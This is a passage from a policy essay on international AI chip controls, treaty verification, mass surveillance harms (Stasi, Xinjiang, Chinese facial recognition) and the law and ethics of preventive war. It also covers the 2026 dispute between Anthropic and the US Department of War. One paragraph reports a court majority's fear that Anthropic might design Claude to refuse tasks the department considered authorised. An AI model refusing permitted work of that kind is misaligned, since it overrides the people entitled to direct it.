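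Scher and colleagues expect a coalition of the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. Denying chips to holdouts is probably the most useful form of pressure, because a country without chip factories would take many years to build them. This would work less well against a country that had already stockpiled smuggled chips. If the coalition had to use force against such a country, it would have fewer places to bomb than if it had to destroy every laboratory that could grow a virus.

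### Why a state might refuse inspectors even if it isn't cheating

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states don't let inspectors look wherever they like. Two rivals could save the money they waste on an arms race by agreeing on limits, but such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat secretly, and unrestricted inspections would remove that fear.

In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. In each period, the first state can secretly pay k for an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the monitors notice it with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the state would be once armed than if the deal collapsed, and S the total value that the deal saves, which is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. With the discount factor δ, the state keeps its promise only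 if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.95, S is 2, G is 8 and k is 0.2. If an attempt to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, monitors must be able to notice at least 22 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, they must be able to notice at least 62 per cent, so a state that can arm quickly has to accept much closer inspection.

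Coe and Vaynman mainly argue that there is also an upper limit on how much inspection a deal can allow. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how someone might attack it. If they learn too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Suppose that in the example any inspection able to catch more than half of failed attempts would also make a successful attack too easy. A deal is then possible with the slower weapon but not with the faster one, even if neither side wants to cheat.

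Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials worry that giving inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman therefore think Saddam obstructed inspections to stay alive, and they disagree with investigators who thought he was bluffing to deter Iran. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

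Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production, which only inspectors could have monitored. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

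These cases matter because the arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and states may have had other reasons to keep arming. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing to make a deal before it is worth working out how to verify it. Political upheaval may create that willingness. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

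A dominant AI power would make the problem worse, because it could do more damage with anything its inspectors learned. The treaty's chip register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a state is less likely to break out of the treaty if others could quickly disable its chips. But a weak government might reasonably see the register as a step towards being disarmed. It would have less to lose from inspections of commercial data centres, whose locations are often public, than from inspections of military ones.

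### Revealing only the necessary fact

Structured transparency, which Bostrom suggests as a safeguard for mass surveillance, might help here too. Monitors would need several parties' consent and would learn only the fact they need. Coe and Vaynman describe a simple version from the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspecting almost any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually put a sensor at the exit of a Soviet missile factory, where it showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

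In 2014, physicists proposed a method in which the owner of a warhead secretly preloads a set of detectors with the opposite of the pattern that a genuine warhead should produce when neutrons pass through it. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns cancel out and every detector gives the same reading, so the inspector learns that the warhead is real but nothing about its design. To prevent cheating, the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on which warhead.

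Inspectors could monitor chips in a similar way. A data centre could keep encrypted records of all its work, and inspectors could ask to rerun a random sample without seeing the rest. If 1 per cent of the records concealed forbidden training, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

But the sample would reveal nothing about undeclared chips. To confirm that a country has no secret data centre, inspectors have to search the places where one might be, and the country may have good reasons to keep them out. Sometimes the fact they need to learn is itself dangerous to reveal, such as the location of a bunker. A neutral organisation could do the inspecting and report only whether the state had complied, but each side would have to trust it to be honest and to keep spies out. Iraq's experience suggests that such trust is hard to establish.

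Requiring several parties to consent protects against misuse. If three of five independent bodies must agree before anyone can open a record, and each is 10 per cent likely to be corrupt, the chance that corrupt bodies alone could open it is below 1 per cent. But the same requirement can protect a state that cheats. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of every member of the governing council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. Both would also run their own intelligence operations, which helps, but those depend on spies and satellites and lack the privacy safeguards. Excluding the accused state from the vote would remove the loophole, but neither country would likely join on those terms.

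### How a limit erodes

Apart from the effect of design improvements, a nuclear bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1945. But the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling as researchers improve the methods. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would need 10,000/3^5, or about 41, after five years.

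The rate is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the yearly fall was fourfold.

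| Assumed yearly fall | Chips needed after five years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.8-fold | 529 | 11.0 |
| 3-fold | 41 | 5.9 |
| 4-fold | 10 | 4.6 |
| 5.3-fold | 2 or 3 | 3.9 |

None of these estimates measures dangerous abilities directly. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that past improvements helped small models much less than large ones, so small clusters may become dangerous more slowly than the table implies. But the table assumes that chips do not improve. If new chips also did a third more work each year, the 41 would fall to about ten.

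Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, those with 1,000 may or may not be, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard. At the threefold yearly rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips now would need fewer than 100 in a little over four years. Ten thousand H100s and their equipment draw roughly 14 megawatts, while the 41 needed after five years would draw less than a supermarket.

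The limits on training weaken in the same way. A model that needs 10^24 operations today would take two years to train on 16 unmonitored chips. After two years of progress at the threefold rate, it would take about 81 days. After a little more than four years, it would need fewer than 10^22 operations, and anyone could train it without permission. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, and Scher and colleagues mention a possible cut from 16 chips to eight. But each cut would bring more small owners under inspection. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such advance would cut a task that needs 10,000 chips to about 1,400 chips, with little warning.

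Erosion also makes a deal harder to reach. When cheating takes fewer chips, it is more likely to succeed before anyone notices, so inspections must be more intrusive, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

### Would early limits prevent worse surveillance later?

If the trend continues, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want governments to act while monitoring big data centres is still enough. Delay also lets more finished models spread, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft would allow, and had released many of them openly. The draft could only forbid large modifications to those.

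Even an early limit on chips would erode as researchers found better methods, so the draft bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. If the ban slowed the yearly fall in the number of chips needed from threefold to 1.3-fold, 16 chips would be enough for the 10,000-chip task after about 25 years instead of six.

To enforce that ban, governments would have to watch people. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and placing auditors inside some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Even the larger group is fewer than one in 100,000 people worldwide, so watching them would be a tiny burden compared with Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. It would also miss some of the people who matter, because a few researchers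 with ordinary computers might find a new approach without telling anyone.

Governments want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies as a general problem in arms control. This problem weakens the case for early limits on AI chips. The civilian losses would begin at once, while the surveillance that the limits are meant to prevent might never become necessary if defences improved or small models remained harmless. To reduce these losses, the draft allows existing models to run and exempts self-driving cars and medicine.

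In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest a less demanding first step. Governments could build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before agreeing to use it. This resembles Bostrom's idea of a surveillance system that stays mostly idle, but is more practical because tracking chips doesn't require billions of people to wear a device. If governments waited several years before using it, though, the register would no longer include every cluster that mattered.

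Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is not a complete strategy. Twenty-five years would be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safe and to prepare defences against the weapons it might help to build. Otherwise governments would still have to decide, a generation later, whether to search people's homes for computers.

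## What does pervasive surveillance do to the people watched?

A search of someone's home does harm even if the police are polite and find nothing. Watching a whole population would do such harm on a much larger scale. Four kinds of harm have different causes:

1. **Loss of privacy:** somebody observes what a person would have kept to herself.
2. **Self-censorship:** people avoid lawful acts because they think someone may be watching.
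3. **Wrongful suspicion:** the watchers mistake a harmless person for a dangerous one.
4. **Repression:** the watchers use what they learn against critics, political opponents or disliked minorities.

Even if the watchers were honest, people would lose privacy, because being watched is itself the harm. They would also censor themselves, because they can't check how the watchers behave and so act on what they fear. Honest watchers would also make mistakes, since most alarms would be false even with very accurate software. Only repression requires somebody to abuse the system, and even that depends on what counts as abuse, since an official who reports an opposition party's meeting is following the rules where the law bans such parties.

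### Informers and readers

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers, roughly one informer for every hundred East Germans. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether the places with the most informers still differed from other places after reunification in 1990.

Simply comparing counties that had more informers with those that had fewer could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited most heavily where people were already poor or rebellious. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of internal administrative borders. These counties had much in common, but different regional Stasi offices supervised them, and some offices recruited more informers than others. They used these regional differences to predict how densely the Stasi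 had spied on each county.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that people in the more heavily spied-on counties persistently trusted one another and institutions less. In an earlier version of their paper (2016), they also reported less social activity, lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away, with the economic effects lasting through the 1990s and 2000s.

The study compares more and less surveillance within a dictatorship, so we can't infer from it what surveillance would do in a free country. It also can't fully separate the effects of the spying from those of the ruined careers and imprisonment that often followed. Bostrom's freedom tags might damage trust between neighbours less than informers did, because being recorded by a camera isn't a betrayal by a friend. But the effects of Stasi surveillance lasted many years after the Stasi closed in 1990. A government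 that plans to watch everyone only until vaccines or other defences are ready shouldn't assume that the harm will end when the surveillance does.

Wikipedia readers in 2013 had much less to fear than East Germans, but Penney's *Chilling Effects* found that they visited articles on subjects related to terrorism less often after Snowden's revelations that June. The study compared traffic before and after the revelations for 48 such articles, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Traffic dropped by nearly 30 per cent, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). It dropped further for the topics that people in a survey had rated as especially sensitive.

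That last result makes fear a more likely explanation than a general loss of interest in terrorism. Page views don't show who stopped reading or whether they found the same information elsewhere, and other news in the same months may also have affected the traffic. Still, reading these articles was legal, and there was no sign that the NSA had punished anyone for it, so the study is reasonable evidence that surveillance can cause self-censorship even when no one abuses it.

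A search for biological weapons would probably make people cautious about studying biology. A student who worried that reading about smallpox might bring an inspector to her door might choose another subject, even if she could have become a vaccine researcher. A determined plotter would have more reason than the student to accept the risk or find a way to read unobserved.

### Xinjiang

Chinese authorities built something close to a working system of preventive policing in Xinjiang, a western region where about 12 million Uyghurs live. The government presented it as a response to terrorism, after attacks that included a 2014 market bombing that killed dozens of people in Ürümqi, the regional capital. At its centre was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a computer system that combined information from checkpoints, cameras, phone scans and home visits, and produced lists of people for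 officials to investigate.

Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials used with the platform and published an analysis of its code in 2019. Officials used the app to record details as personal as blood type. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, rarely talking to neighbours and using a phone registered to someone else. The app's designers also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. Much of the selection seems to have relied on simple rules of the form "if someone does this, investigate", with little sophisticated prediction.

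According to a police bulletin that journalists later published, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention, so they detained about two-thirds of the people flagged. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the region's prefectures, and concluded that the authorities had detained the vast majority for lawful behaviour. The platform had flagged one woman because of calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister.

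The system had recorded the calls correctly, so better software would not have saved her. Officials had decided that contact with certain countries was suspicious, and the system applied that decision to her. Judged by the aim of preventing terrorism, this is wrongful suspicion, but the choice of rules also made it repression of a minority.

The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational schools, says all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019, and points out that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks for years. The surveillance may well have prevented some. But mass detention can prevent attacks even if the method of choosing whom to detain is nearly useless. Suppose the authorities detained a million people, a figure within the range of outside estimates, and caught all of the 1,000 people who would have taken part in attacks. Then 999 of every 1,000 detainees would have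 been harmless. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

### Cameras and protest

Elsewhere in China, local governments have used facial recognition against unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of unrest with government purchases and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their areas. The data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog.

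To find out whether these purchases worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how many people protest but has nothing to do with the police. Weather suited to protest increased unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology discouraged people from protesting. Beraja and colleagues also found that the government contracts helped AI companies innovate, so repression and technical progress supported each other.

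The incidents come from a database built on news reports, so tighter censorship in the same places could make a fall in protest look larger than it was. Police who buy cameras may also hire more officers, which could itself reduce protest. Even so, the result should worry anyone who wants to use surveillance only against catastrophic weapons. Facial recognition makes everyone in a crowd easier to identify, so it can deter people protesting over unpaid wages as well as people with a bomb.

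### Interpretation without staff

The Stasi could record far more than its officers could listen to. Watching one person for 16 waking hours every day takes almost three full-time officers. Watching all 16 million East Germans this way would have taken about 45 million officers.

AI removes most of that limit. Someone who says 16,000 words a day, a typical number, produces about 8 million tokens a year (tokens are the pieces of words that language models process). At ten cents per million tokens, about the price of the cheapest commercial models in 2025, processing a year's transcript would cost around 80 cents per person, or about $270 million for 340 million Americans. Turning the speech into text would cost more than that, and interpreting continuous video would cost more still, but neither would require large numbers of people to listen or watch.

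AI can also combine records that reveal little by themselves. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) warned that powerful AI could assemble data on people's movements, web browsing and contacts into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A visit to a clinic, a search for a lawyer and a week of calls to one friend could together reveal a pregnancy or a divorce.

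Software that interprets messages better can reduce wrongful suspicion. An older program might flag every mention of a bomb, while a good language model can usually recognise a joke or the plot of a novel. But it has to interpret the conversation to do this, which makes the loss of privacy worse. Human staff are also a check on their employers, because they can refuse orders or leak them, as Snowden did. A government that replaced them with software would lose that check, which might help a dictatorship to last.

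### What the law and the companies allow

American law allows much of this surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without one. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate didn't pass it.

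The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since February 2025 it has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places and the use of profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. But police may use live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, and the law doesn't cover AI that governments use exclusively for national security. A search for biological weapons would probably fall under one of these exceptions.

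Because the law leaves so much open, the terms on which companies sell their AI have become an important limit on surveillance. In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused to drop them. He argued that some mass surveillance, such as buying data without a warrant, was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

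The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department also objected to letting a contractor decide what the armed forces could do. That objection has some force, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But if the department already regarded all such surveillance as illegal, it would have given up little by accepting an explicit ban.

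On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation usually associated with foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department the next day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The original terms allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this wording didn't explicitly cover public or commercially available data. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with purchased data. OpenAI also said the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services.

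Critics found gaps in the new wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the word "deliberate", because agencies often rely on data about Americans that they collect incidentally. For example, an agency that intercepts a foreigner's messages also gets the messages of any American who writes to him. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that the government could change the policies that define lawful use. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. OpenAI also runs its models on its own cloud, with software and staff to detect forbidden uses. Outsiders can't judge how well this works, because they have seen only part of the contract and none of the classified use.

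Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply risk in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled in August that they were illegal. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin concluded officials had wanted to punish the company for its criticism and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its models. She accepted that the Defense Department could choose another supplier.

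In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case under a different law. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

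Neither ruling settled how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed Lin's decision but said people's privacy shouldn't depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he called on Congress to write the limits into law.

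Both companies' restrictions also apply only to domestic surveillance. Anthropic supports using its models for lawful foreign intelligence, and the ban in OpenAI's contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals". If the United States became the dominant AI power and searched the world for hidden weapons, about 96 per cent of the people it watched would be outside its borders, and these restrictions would give them almost no protection.

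### The case for being watched

Bostrom thinks reliable surveillance could also make ordinary life better by preventing crime and allowing governments to punish people less harshly. If police catch one thief in twenty and each one caught spends 20 months in prison, thieves serve an average of one month per theft. If police caught every thief, one-month sentences would produce the same average. Criminologists generally find that a high chance of getting caught deters people more than a long sentence does, so even shorter sentences might be enough.

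Existing cameras have achieved much less than this. In a 2019 review of 40 years of research, Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. Cameras had the largest effect in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime. Ordinary cameras miss most of what people do, so Bostrom's system might do far better. But milder punishment would require new laws. Legislators wrote many of today's rules expecting most offenders to go unpunished, and a government that enforced every rule perfectly without changing the penalties would punish nearly everybody.

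Bostrom also suggests that surveillance could increase trust. A parent could leave a child with a stranger, or a lender could deal with an unknown borrower, knowing that any abuse would be discovered. Recordings could also clear people of false accusations. The evidence from East Germany suggests that surveillance reduces trust, but the Stasi's informers worked in secret and sometimes lied. A system that everybody knew about, and whose recordings an accused person could use in court, might damage trust less or even increase it. Nobody has tested this in a country where people could safely complain about the system.

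### Monitors that report only prohibited acts

One proposal, a form of structured transparency, would keep some of these benefits while exposing less of people's lives. An AI monitor would interpret everything it recorded, report only acts on a fixed list, such as assembling a biological weapon, and delete the rest. American law has a rough precedent in sniffer dogs. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed police to use a drug-sniffing dog around a lawfully stopped car without any specific suspicion of drugs, reasoning that a dog trained to react only to illegal drugs reveals nothing that a person has a right to keep private. Justice David Souter objected that real dogs make mistakes, citing tests in which they wrongly signalled drugs 12.5 to 60 per cent of the time.

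Such a monitor would greatly reduce the loss of privacy for people who mainly mind others knowing their secrets, because an officer would never see their arguments, illnesses or love affairs. It would do less for those who think privacy means deciding who or what may enter their homes. They would still live with a microphone they couldn't switch off, and its owner could change what it reported.

Self-censorship would fall only if people knew what was on the list and believed that the monitor kept to it. But a precise list of the steps in making a virus would help plotters avoid detection, and might teach them how to make one. Governments would have to keep parts of the list vague or secret, and cautious people would then avoid anything that might be close to it. Independent auditors could inspect the full list, though the public would have to trust them.

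Some innocent people would still come under suspicion. Monitoring for a short list of acts should cause fewer false alarms than searching for anything odd, but vaccine research could still set them off. Deleting everything else also makes mistakes harder to correct, because an innocent person might need last month's recordings to explain what she was doing. The system could let people keep encrypted copies of their own recordings, but a later government might force them to open those copies.

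The monitor would protect people from a corrupt officer looking for embarrassing secrets, since he would have nothing to search. It would do little about repression through the government's own rules. Officials in Xinjiang also had a list, which included foreign phone calls. A government that wanted to stop protests could add unauthorised meetings to the monitor's list, perhaps with a single software update, and every tag already in use would start reporting them.

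## Who could have the right to disarm others?

A government that watches its own citizens may be able to claim authority because they chose it. A dominant power that disarmed or monitored other countries would need another source of authority, because the people there would have had no vote. International law, the obvious source, rarely allows a state to attack another that has not attacked it.

### The law

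Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945), states may not threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. Article 42 lets the Security Council take military action when sanctions are not enough to keep the peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Kaufman, a philosopher who thinks preventive war can be morally justified, accepts that under the Charter only the Security Council may use preventive force. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so the Council cannot authorise an attack on any of them or on a state that one of them protects.

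Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Those who think it may strike first usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned it. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, lawyers have concluded from the dispute that the state must have no other remedy and must use no more force than the danger requires.

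This test would allow a state to hit missiles that an enemy is fueling, but not a laboratory that might produce a virus in two years. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that governments had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to weapons that an enemy could hide and use without warning. A virus does pose this problem, because outsiders may see nothing between the first experiments and the outbreak. But a state allowed to attack before the danger is visible no longer has to show that it is imminent. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan concludes that the administration was claiming a right to preventive war under the less controversial name of pre-emption.

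The UN Security Council applied the law to preventive attacks most clearly after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In Resolution 487, it condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called the raid a serious threat to the IAEA's whole safeguards system, since Iraq had accepted inspections and the agency had found them satisfactory. The Council's record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution. But the Council imposed no penalty, and Iraq never received the redress.

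### Judging the attacks on Iran

Governments disagreed about the attacks on Iran in June 2025. The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while about twenty Arab and Muslim states condemned its attack. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. President Emmanuel Macron of France shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, but said the American strikes had no legal basis. This time the Council passed no resolution condemning the attackers.

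Some lawyers defended Israel's strikes on Iran by arguing that the two countries were already at war, because they had exchanged missiles in 2024 and Iran had supplied weapons to militias that attacked Israel. If so, the strikes continued that war, and Israel didn't need to show that a nuclear attack was imminent. But the right of self-defence against an earlier attack doesn't last indefinitely. If it did, two hostile states that had once exchanged fire could lawfully bomb each other whenever they liked.

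Legal critics of the February 2026 attack on Iran were unusually blunt. Common Dreams' *Experts Worldwide Agree* (2026) quotes two law professors, Adil Ahmad Haque, who called it a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter, and Marko Milanovic, who called it "manifestly illegal". Haque thought Iran had also broken the law by firing drones at American allies that had taken no part. The attackers' explanations differed. Gurmendi (2026), in *International Law Is Clear. Trump’s War on Iran Is Illegal*, rejected the claim that the strikes were "preemptive", while Dawn's *DEATH OF THE ‘RULES-BASED ORDER’* reports that Israel called them "preventive", a category with no basis in the law of self-defence. The United States later sent the Security Council a letter invoking Article 51. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, found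 that the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack.

More than 100 US-based experts signed a letter making similar criticisms, according to Tehran Times' *Over 100 legal experts warn US strikes on Iran may breach international* (2026). Tehran Times is Iranian and Common Dreams campaigns against the war, so neither was seeking out lawyers who approved of it. But the attack fails even the more permissive standard of the letter's signatories, who would accept an imminent threat, whereas Haque requires an armed attack. Iran posed no imminent nuclear threat in February 2026, and the two governments had talks planned for the following week, so the United States could hardly claim it had no other choice.

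### When might prevention be just?

An illegal act can still be morally right, and several philosophers have asked whether preventive war ever is. In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He begins with the usual argument for prevention, that a state may fight now to protect its security if fighting later would be worse. He thinks a general rule allowing this would cause far too many wars. India and Pakistan could both claim the right to attack, and so could most other pairs of hostile neighbours.

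Luban adds that such a rule would cover exactly the cases that leaders judge worst. They would have to estimate what another government might do years later, which that government may not know itself. The rule would also make rivals more dangerous to each other, because each would know that the other was permitted to attack and so would have more reason to attack. These problems could arise even if every government were honest, and some would exaggerate threats on purpose.

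Luban nevertheless allows a narrow exception for what he calls rogue states. To qualify, a state must be militaristic, have an ideology that approves of violence, have a record of acting on that ideology, and be building up the means to threaten others. An attack by such a state may be nearly certain even if it is years away. He therefore suggests treating an attack as imminent if it is probable enough, perhaps 80 per cent likely, rather than if it is about to happen.

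The probability must come from evidence about the state's plans, not from adding up yearly risks. In Luban's example, an attack has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, so the chance of one within *N* years is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 80 per cent after a little more than 15 years. A government that reasoned this way could call almost any long-standing enemy an imminent threat, even though a 10 per cent yearly risk suggests that the enemy does not currently mean to attack. Luban would accept proof that Saddam Hussein was trying to get a nuclear weapon and give it to terrorists, but not a worry that one of his successors might.

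Luban also limits the right to attack to the state under threat. Iraqi weapons would mostly have threatened Iran and Israel, so he thinks the United States couldn't have used this exception in 2003 even if Iraq had still been developing nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, Israel had a better claim than the United States to attack Iran. But Israel would still have needed strong evidence that Iran was building a bomb it intended to use, and the IAEA had found no systematic effort to build one.

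This restriction would do little to limit a dominant AI power that feared an engineered virus, because a virus that spreads everywhere threatens every state. Another of Luban's restrictions would limit it more, because he allows prevention only against an armed attack on a people's basic rights, not to protect a high standard of living. Otherwise, he says, Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor by its dependence on imported raw materials. A dominant power could therefore act to save its people from a virus, but not because paying the threatener had become expensive. Many of the cases in which a power would lose less by striking than by bargaining would fail this test.

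Dominance also changes Luban's argument against the general rule. If only one state can safely use a permission to attack, the permission is less likely to start wars between equals. The greater danger, which he mentions more briefly, is that strong states will suppress weaker ones forever by attacking every rival that tries to arm. A dominant power with a violent record might itself meet his definition of a rogue state. Its potential victims would then have the right to attack it but would lack the means.

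### Harming people who have done nothing yet

McMahan asks what the people under attack have done to lose their protection from being killed. In one of his examples, doctors discover that a five-year-old boy has a combination of genes that makes him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. McMahan thinks locking the boy up for life might be permissible if nothing less would protect other people. But it would still wrong him, because he hasn't done anything, and society would owe him compensation that it doesn't owe to a convicted murderer.

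McMahan's other main example is a patient who will soon be completely paralysed for a time. An enemy has worked out a detailed plan to kill him while he can't move, and the police don't believe the patient. McMahan thinks it is permissible for the patient to kill the enemy first if he has no other way to survive. Unlike the boy, the enemy has made himself responsible for the danger. McMahan thinks the enemy would be responsible even if he had only formed a firm intention to kill.

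A state that plans an unjust attack resembles the paralysed patient's enemy. But a preventive war mostly kills soldiers, who may know nothing of the plan when the war starts. Some would have left the army before their government could carry out the attack. McMahan sees some merit in the idea that soldiers become responsible by enlisting, since they commit themselves to obeying orders. Even so, conscripts would bear very little responsibility. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice.

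McMahan thinks the raid on Osirak may have been one of the rare justified cases, partly because he believes it killed nobody, but eleven people died. He also assumes that Iraq planned to use the reactor for weapons, which later evidence has made doubtful. If a philosopher this cautious can misjudge the facts of his best example more than twenty years after the raid, a government deciding in a few weeks will probably do worse.

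A dominant AI power might meet some of McMahan's objections. Accurate weapons could destroy a laboratory without harming conscripts in their barracks, and the scientists designing a virus are much more responsible for it than the conscripts are. McMahan also says that a device which infallibly detected intentions would profoundly change the moral and legal status of prevention. AI surveillance might come closer to that than any spy has, but only the dominant power would be able to check whether its surveillance was wrong.

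McMahan also discusses an easier case, in which a state has already committed an offence that makes a later attack more likely. If Iraq had still held forbidden weapons in 2003, it would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire. He thinks that could have made it liable to preventive action, although the breach alone wouldn't have justified a war. A treaty banning certain laboratories could create the same liability in the case of a virus, because a state that joined and then secretly built such a laboratory would have done wrong before anyone attacked it. This argument wouldn't apply to a state that had never signed, unless building a viral weapon is wrong regardless of what a state has signed.

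### Making the attacker answer for mistakes

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose allowing some preventive force and penalizing governments that misuse it. A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial commission judge the attack afterwards. If the commission found that the state had been wrong about the threat or had used too much force, the state would face penalties. States that had opposed a justified attack could also face penalties. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would apply similar rules.

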